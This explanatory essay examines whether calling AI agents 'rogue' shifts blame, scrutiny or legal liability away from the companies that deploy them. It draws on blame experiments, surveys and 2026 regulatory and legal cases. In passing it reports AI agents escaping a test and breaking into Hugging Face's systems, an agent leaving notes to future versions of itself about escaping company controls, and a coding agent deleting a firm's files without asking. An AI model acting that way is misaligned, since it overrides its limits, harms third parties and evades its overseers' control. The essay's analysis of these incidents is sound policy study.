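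Separate ratings are also imperfect. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which reports experiments on blame for owners and their artificial agents, cautions that people who rate two parties side by side may compare them. Both parties might get more blame if each were the only candidate for it.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants gave separate ratings from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. The table shows the average blame in four versions of the story, each judged by 50 to 80 people.

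| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI set itself the goal of gaining power and chose hacking | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

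The first row is a case of misuse, and participants mostly blamed the user. When the AI chose the crime, they mostly blamed the AI. That is reasonable, since asking for money is not a crime. More surprisingly, participants blamed an AI that sought power for itself no more than one that had picked a bad method, and they blamed the user no less. These results therefore don't show that stories about power-seeking machines are especially likely to shift blame away from people.

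The last row gives the critics more support. The user made the same request as in the second row, but participants blamed him over 20 points less when the story divided the machine into two parts, even though they could assign any amount of blame to each of the three parties. This resembles Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, except that the extra hands are software. The comparison is between separate groups in separate studies, so the result needs to be replicated.

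Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible. With the developer added, the user's ratings fell and the AI's stayed about the same. When the AI chose the crime instead of following orders, its blame rose from 49 to 68, but the developer's did not change significantly. The developer's misconduct differed between these two versions, so the test is imperfect, but it is the most direct evidence on whether blame is a fixed sum. It suggests that blaming an AI reduces the blame on its user much more than the blame on its developer.

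The user and the developer do seem to compete for blame. If so, whether a news story mentions the developer at all may matter more than whether its verbs make the AI sound human. Axios's OpenAI headline and the BBC's both mention the developer, though the BBC's also says "went rogue".

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three less reassuring studies, which found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more for wrongdoing. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo also found that they hold the humans involved less accountable. But perceiving a mind in an AI is different from reading a description of it as an agent, and Hou and colleagues' texts show that it can be hard to change people's views with words alone.

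### When people have to divide the blame

Courts often make people divide responsibility into shares, so how they divide it can have consequences there. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested this in a mock-jury experiment on "blame leakage". Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four accidents, splitting the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and, in the first round only, the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one case.

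Three participants initially divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they had to leave out the AI, one gave the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, which raised the company's to 47%. The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%, down from 40%.

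In 73% of the 97 verdicts that placed some fault on the AI, the victim or the user took on part of that fault. Much of this was proportional scaling, as with the second participant, but in 27% the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share. This is a concern for victims, because each point of fault can reduce their compensation. But every participant could blame the AI at the start. Without a comparison group that never had that option, nobody can tell how much fault the company would have received in the first place. Some participants may also have changed their minds on a second look.

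In one of the accidents, which closely resembles the PocketOS deletion, an AI system wipes a business's files without asking, after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault and declined to "put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company behind it. Another gave the AI 35%, but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Both treated the AI as something that can be at fault, but only the first used this to excuse the company.

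Participants who thought everyday AI systems were more human-like blamed the AI in these cases only slightly more (the correlations were about 0.1). In an earlier part of their work, Epstein and colleagues had found a much clearer link between seeing the AI artist as human-like and holding it responsible. The difference may be because they had asked people about the same AI they were judging.

### Replacing a person with a machine

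Companies may gain more from handing a decision to a machine than from how they describe the machine afterwards. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 Americans about a software firm that hired almost no women. Some were told that a human resources specialist had been giving female applicants low scores, and others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap appeared in five further studies, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, where it was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations. People's assumption that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice statistically explained the difference.

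Bigman and colleagues also asked 458 other people about their outrage at the firm itself, rather than at the act. Before these participants heard of any discrimination, their outrage at the firm averaged 24 when an algorithm did the screening and 11 when a person did. Afterwards the averages were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. The news raised outrage less when the firm used an algorithm, but the firm ended up facing no less outrage. In the last study, however, people were less likely to consider a firm legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

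Telling people who built the algorithm can restore some of the outrage. In another of the studies, participants were angrier when the programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a discriminatory explanation for an AI's decision likewise increased blame on the AI's developer and user, but not on the AI.

The pattern is different for cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver ready to step in. When one was a human and the other a machine, and both made a mistake that led to a death, participants consistently blamed the machine less. When both were human or both were machines, participants blamed them about equally, so the difference doesn't come from which one was the main driver. Rafaela Vasquez likewise received more blame than the software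 after the Uber crash in Tempe, where both failed. This pattern fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. It also means that an automated driver can receive less blame than a human without anyone describing it as a culprit.

*Road rage against the machine*, by contrast, reports that people tend to blame autonomous machines more than humans for identical harm. The findings may differ because Awad and colleagues' participants judged a human and a machine that had both failed in the same accident, while participants in other experiments judged separate accidents. When the machine was driving alone, there was no careless human to blame instead.

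Using AI can also increase how much a person is blamed. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 participants across four countries, British participants blamed people more for harmful writing produced with a language model than for harmful writing produced unaided. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which compared the United States, Japan and Germany, participants in all three countries were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI systems those humans were overseeing.

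### Blaming AI for one's own wrongs

Most of these participants were outsiders with no personal stake. People who took part in a wrong have a reason to judge it differently, and *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) tested whether they do in three studies with 1,259 participants.

One of them had 587 American participants, about half of whom read about someone who has $10 to share with a stranger and keeps $8. The person first asks Delphi, an AI adviser on moral questions, which calls the split either ethical or unethical. Some participants imagined being this person, and others imagined that it was someone called Riley. They then rated the conduct from -50 (very bad) to 50 (very good). Participants judged themselves more leniently than others judged Riley only when Delphi had approved the split and so could share the responsibility (-12 versus -21). When Delphi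 had objected, they judged themselves more harshly (-18 versus -13).

The effect was smaller in a story about a self-driving Tesla that hits a pedestrian after its owner has chosen an aggressive driving mode. People rated themselves at -33 and another owner at -36. They also rated the car's ability to perceive and act for itself 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the car was their own. So wanting an excuse can lead people to believe that a machine has agency. All the transgressions were imaginary, and the bias would probably be stronger in someone with a job or a lawsuit at stake.

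This research did not study companies, but it gives a reason to be careful with their explanations. Jake Cooper, for example, had an obvious interest in blaming a "rogue customer AI" for what happened on Railway's platform, though he may also have believed that explanation.

AI may make people more willing to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating earned more money. Participants asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. A vague instruction lets people say afterwards that the machine chose the method.

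In Carro and Lagnado's table, blame on the user fell from 87 to 50 when he had named only the goal, which suggests that this excuse works. Their user was innocent, but an outsider can't always tell an innocent request for money from a knowing one. People may not lose much goodwill by choosing to delegate, either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants behaved about as generously when another person had chosen to let a language model decide as when chance had assigned the model, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of generosity. A company that gives an agent a sales target and no rules would be well placed to benefit, however anyone words the story. OpenAI's case differs because it had told its agents which method to use.

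### From vignettes to courts, regulators and scandals

Carro and Lagnado think their results matter for law because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. The mock jurors were closer to real ones, since they learned some legal tests of fault and had to give percentages. But real jurors also hear lawyers for both sides and argue with each other before they decide. A victim's lawyer has good reason to remind them who built the machine, and the experiments in which people learned about the developer suggest this would work. Companies don't start with an advantage either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Hans, who found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, though they are also suspicious of people who claim to have been injured.

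Vignettes are less useful for predicting what regulators will do. Investigators can demand documents and spend months reading them, while most of these participants judged a case from one paragraph in a few minutes. How a company describes an incident could still affect whether a regulator opens an investigation, but blame ratings can't measure that.

Real scandals also differ in that people meet the same phrases repeatedly, from sources they trust or distrust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that companies could blame failures on their AI "agent", and calls for controlled studies that follow people over time to measure how much human-like framing matters. Even a small effect could be important across millions of readers.

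Experimenters also give their participants the facts at the start. People who read about Dr. A.I. learned in the first paragraph which company had made it and that the patients' families were preparing to sue. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, federal investigators took two months to publish even a preliminary report. If describing machines as autonomous protects companies, it may do so during periods like this, by making reporters and readers less inclined to ask what the company did. An experiment in which participants are told about the company's role from the start would not detect that effect.

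## Do warnings of uncontrollable AI draw scrutiny away from companies?

Critics claim that warnings of uncontrollable AI draw attention away from the biased or badly tested products that companies sell, and that AI companies gain from the warnings. After months of stories about rogue agents, people could blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in as much as ever and still pay less attention to other companies' products. Either claim could be true without the other, since a warning might attract investors without distracting anyone, or hurt the company that gave it even if it did distract the public.

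### Catastrophe headlines and other worries

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to the editorial, notes that the question whether AI threatens humanity's survival had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Neither the editorial nor the reply settles whether people who hear doomsday warnings worry less about anything else.

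Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

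One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

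As one would expect, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| What participants rated about present harms | Study and scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
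| AI's capability of causing them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance.

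Only one row supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter somewhat less. But in Study 3, which was larger and which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, the change was tiny and in the other direction. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

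A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read five headlines in one sitting, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about harms, not about companies, and a reader could stay just as worried about biased hiring software but lose interest in the companies that sell it.

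The warnings may also hold the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the general public.

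### Searches, grants and a summit in 2023

Events in the spring of 2023 offer a rough test that doesn't rely on surveys. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the pause letter came a week later, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. In *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald checked whether interest in present harms fell afterwards. Grunewald works in AI governance and reports being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

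Interest in other AI harms mostly did not fall. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" kept rising. Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Grunewald found no clear effect for most other topics. Emily Bender and two other critics of AI hype gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings.

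Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the League, had warned in October that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts money and "legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order on AI (since revoked) that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

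Grunewald found one piece of evidence on the other side, the AI Safety Summit that Britain's government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald accepts that an international meeting has reason to focus on global dangers, but still counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

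All of this evidence is weak, as Grunewald says of each part. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the August funding before the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing fast in 2023, and a topic can attract more searches and money even as its share of the total shrinks.

Grunewald is more persuasive on the theory. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that attention is limited and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. Grunewald agrees but points out that attention to uncontrollable AI could come from subjects unrelated to AI. A scare about one danger of a technology may also get people reading about its other dangers.

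Grunewald concludes that the dispute is a poor use of time, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would stop arguing about distraction. But two people could agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether regulators go easier on a company that talks about that risk.

### Why opinion and agendas need different tests

AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that objected to treating AGI as inevitable, has published a much harsher account of 2023. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies to cigarette makers. From 1953, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a much bigger harm that hasn't happened yet, which makes present harms look small.

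Kayser-Bril points to an American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021, which discuss the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had adopted in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

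This shows that the agenda changed, but not why. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and their abilities gave officials a separate reason to add to the list of risks. Adding extinction to that list doesn't remove discrimination from it. Kayser-Bril also offers no evidence that fear of extinction led von der Leyen to weaken the law, and complaints about its cost might have led her to do so instead. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it too.

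The detail about voluntary rules matters more than the lists. Officials who come to believe only a few companies understand a danger may let those companies write the rules, even if every present harm stays on the agenda.

Hoes and Gilardi could be right about the public and Kayser-Bril could also be right about Brussels. Survey respondents can worry about many risks at once, but a parliament that spends a week on extinction can't spend the same week on benefit claims, and a summit with four roundtables can cover only so many topics. A few hundred officials, advisers and lobbyists also decide most of what a government works on, and voters may hardly notice when those priorities change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the survey results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'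 attention.

To test the claim about agendas, someone would have to count hearings, staff hours and enforcement cases on a present harm before and after the warnings. Ideally, they would compare a country where politicians took up the warnings with one where they did not. Grunewald's list of bills comes closest to such a test. Members of the US Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy between June and November 2023, but introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort.

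### How a company could gain by warning about its own product

It seems odd that a company would advertise its product as a threat to humanity. The explanation that critics give has several steps:

1. A company announces that its next models may be too powerful to control.
2. Investors hear that the models are powerful, and put in more money.
3. Worried legislators turn for advice to the few companies that build such models.
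4. Those companies recommend audits, tests and security measures that cost roughly the same whatever a firm's size.
5. Small rivals can't afford them, so the companies in the lead stay there.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on the rules being a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. Suppose obeying them costs each company $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

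The second step has less evidence. Companies tell investors that their agents are hazardous as well as impressive. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market debut that agents create significant and unpredictable legal risks. Investors were not put off. The Associated Press reported that the sale in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most on record. But they could have bought the shares because Anthropic's products sell well rather than because of the warning, and nobody has separated the two reasons.

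American officials concentrate on the later steps. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate. A week later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies want new regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, thought such companies were asking for "barriers to entry". A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes much the same view to the administration as a whole.

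An honest company would also need the exemption, because the law treats rivals who agree to hold back a product as a cartel, whether they want to raise prices or prevent disasters. The request is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's motives. Ferguson's worry about the effect still applies, because a cartel formed with good intentions also keeps out competitors.

In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of its regulators.

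Sacks and the AI ethics scholars make the same accusation for opposite purposes. Sacks advises a president who has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax and who puts American dominance in AI ahead of regulation. The scholars want stricter rules, written by someone other than the companies.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, thinks the danger is that companies will escape binding rules altogether. On 29 September, AI executives signed an accord at the White House that Trump called a "constitution". He said the industry would police itself and that the agreement was "morally" binding. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan recalled that social media companies had made similar offers a decade earlier and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She also objected to executives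 saying their agents had gone rogue when, according to press reports, the companies had known their systems could behave this way.

Together, these accusations are hard to refute. If a company that asks for strict rules is trying to keep out competitors, and a company that signs voluntary ones is trying to avoid binding laws, then anything a company does confirms the theory. Examining the wording of a company's proposals is more useful.

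Anthropic's draft bill is the best example so far. Politico published it in October, after Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web, the outside evaluators in the draft would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this last part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The draft gives the company-interest argument some real support, since a firm famous for its warnings had written lenient terms for itself. But the people who attacked the bill as too weak were safety advocates. Their fear of uncontrollable AI made them harder on the company, although the critics' theory implies that they would trust it.

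Defenders of the companies reply that firms seeking lenient treatment would not have accepted the restrictions and scrutiny that these firms have. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away a research model, cut its research agents off from the live internet and let METR investigate. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

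Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. OpenAI chose to invite METR, but it also chose what METR could examine. The FTC's subpoenas are compulsory, so receiving one doesn't show that a company welcomes scrutiny. Limits on the most capable models would restrict the leading labs first, but would also prevent competitors from overtaking those labs. The employees' actions are the hardest to explain by profit. On balance, the leaders of these companies may well believe their warnings and still write bills that suit their employers, as people in most industries do.

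### The months after July 2026

Talk of rogue machines did not seem to shield OpenAI in the second half of 2026. Headlines about rogue agents were widespread, and officials who used the same language then pursued the companies.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI. Lieu wrote that the bill addressed a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

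The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers incidents such as a system concealing its own "capability, intention, or action" from whoever monitors it, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Yet every duty in the bill falls on a company. The company must be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and must report an incident within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying the order. In setting a fine, officials would have to consider how culpable the company was.

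The bill would also do little to protect large AI companies from competition. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year, so start-ups would be exempt. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a page on his office's website, Lieu says that the bill also would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those include Chinese models that compete with the American labs' models.

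Critics could find other faults in the bill. Its definitions exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill as written therefore probably doesn't cover the event its sponsors cite in support of it, although a lawyer might argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents got out. The bill also gives victims no compensation, and it exempts what companies submit to the department from freedom of information laws, so a company would have to explain itself to officials but not to the public.

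By early August, 15 state attorneys general had also ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in. All 15 were Republicans, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that they specifically wanted any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. This demand focused on the agent's behaviour, but OpenAI had to comply with it.

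On 24 September, 26 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CALLS ON CONGRESS TO PROTECT AMERICANS WITH COMPREHENSIVE FRAMEWORK* (2026), they said that the agents had escaped a test and done things that would probably have been crimes if a person had done them. They used their explanation of this behaviour to blame the industry's methods. Labs reward models for reaching goals, which the attorneys general said leads the models to take reckless measures, and they said the industry had known about this for years. They asked for government-led responses to incidents, with public findings, and for safety decisions to be made by people who don't have to maximise profit.

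The attorneys general also wanted to keep their own powers. According to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), Keith Ellison insisted that a federal law must not override state regulation of AI. Alarm about catastrophe could reduce scrutiny if it led Congress to pass a law on the most advanced models that also cancelled stricter state laws, since fewer people could then be checking on companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee such models, would in its original form have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that one sponsor published in November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no new text by the end of the month.

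The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September, the day after the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, it wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and it planned to make executives testify. Questions about rogue agents thus led to questions about ordinary consumer protection, much as Grunewald had suggested that one scare might draw people's attention to other harms. On the same day, despite months of headlines about hacking agents, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

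These events are evidence against the strongest version of the distraction claim, that talk of rogue machines reliably shields companies from scrutiny. They are much less informative about weaker versions, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and investigators would have taken an interest in that however it was described. Scrutiny in 2026 might have come sooner or gone further if every newspaper had called the break-in OpenAI's cyberattack, but there is no way to check.

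Two facts reduce this problem a little, though they support different conclusions. The posted text of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so fear of losing control had already produced a bill that puts duties on companies. The incident only helped its sponsors promote it. Talk of uncontrollable AI, however, did little to prompt the FTC's investigation. An official told reporters that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the break-in, and Ferguson dislikes descriptions of AI as human-like.

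Scrutiny may not lead to consequences. At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Khan advised taking the FTC's investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that the president decides what the agency does. The scrutiny also missed some companies. The FTC sent its demands to two that build the most advanced models. Lawyers reviewing the resulting documents have less time to investigate, for example, a firm that sells landlords software for rejecting tenants, though no public record shows which cases they would otherwise have taken up.

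## Can a company escape liability by saying the AI acted on its own?

Scrutiny does little harm to a company unless someone can hold it liable. The best-known attempt to avoid liability by blaming an AI system involved two plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still get the airline's reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied within a week, and emailed Air Canada about a refund over the winter. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to refund the difference.

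Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute them to Air Canada. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It gave no reason for this position, which would also have excused it for its human staff's mistakes. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

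Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

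As Business Law Today notes, this was not a court decision. It was also an easy case, because a chatbot that puts text on a company's web page is much like the rest of the page, unlike a coding agent that sends commands to another firm's servers. Rivers rejected the excuse by denying that the chatbot was a separate actor, as critics do when they say AI systems are not agents.

### California's law against the excuse

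California's legislature instead accepted that an AI system may act autonomously, but ruled this out as a defence. The law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

A defendant can still raise other defences, with evidence about causation, about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of "any other person or entity". Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent cancels a patient's operation without asking anyone, and the patient sues. The clinic can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that the surgeon was ill that day, so the operation would not have happened anyway. It can also argue that nobody could have expected a scheduling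 agent to cancel operations, or that the developer knew about the fault and didn't disclose it.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), acknowledged that no defendant had won with the defence the bill would ban. Its one example of an attempt was Moffatt's case, taken from a BBC article that attributed Rivers's paraphrase to the airline. The law firm Baker Botts, however, writes that some AI developers have tried the defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had worried that the bill might bar any evidence of how an AI system behaved. After senators added the list of defences that would remain available, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, wrote that it clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

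This counts against the critics' claim that talk of autonomous machines helps firms escape liability, at least when a firm makes that argument openly in court. The evidence is limited, because most disputes never reach a judgment and nobody knows how many people gave up after a company blamed the computer. Plaintiffs also still have a good deal to prove under AB 316. A company that can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and how much that helps depends on the kind of liability.

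| Kind of law | Must anyone prove intent? | What someone has to prove | When the AI's unprompted action may help the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | Lack of reasonable care, which caused foreseeable harm | If it made the harm unforeseeable |
| Product liability under the EU's new directive | No | A defect, damage, and a link between them | Rarely, once the product is on the market |
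| US federal consumer protection | No | A practice that is deceptive or unfair to consumers | Rarely |
| US federal hacking crime | Yes | Intentional access without authorisation | Usually, if no person wanted the access |

### Negligence and the unattended barge

According to *AB 316*, a California Legislature analysis of the bill of the same name, a plaintiff in a California negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The cause must also be "proximate", meaning close enough to the harm for a court to hold the defendant responsible. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant intended the harm.

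The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is careless, on Hand's test, if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that monitoring a week of tests costs $20,000, and that without monitoring there is a 1% chance of a break-in costing others $10 million. The expected loss is then $100,000, five times the cost of the monitoring, so going without it is careless. (The sum assumes that monitoring would prevent the break-in.) The barge's intentions don't come into it, and a software agent's don't either. What matters is that somebody left it unattended.

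Autonomy is more likely to matter when a court considers proximate cause. If a shopkeeper leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to rob the house next door, the burglar's free choice may break the causal chain between the shopkeeper's carelessness and the loss. A company could argue that its AI agent's unexpected choice broke the chain in the same way. AB 316 seems to block that argument in California. Elsewhere a company could still try it, but the argument would be weak if the agent's choice was the danger that reasonable care should have guarded against.

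Courts generally require that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. PocketOS could hardly have predicted which command its coding agent would send to Railway, but people had known for years that software with too much access can delete things. Warnings about uncontrollable AI therefore help plaintiffs show that a harm was foreseeable. Now that OpenAI has publicly described how its agents broke into Hugging Face, any AI company would find it hard to tell a jury that it had never heard of such a thing. OpenAI's account is less useful in a claim about the break-in itself, since it was published afterwards, but the company's own records of the alarm in June would serve as evidence of foreseeability instead.

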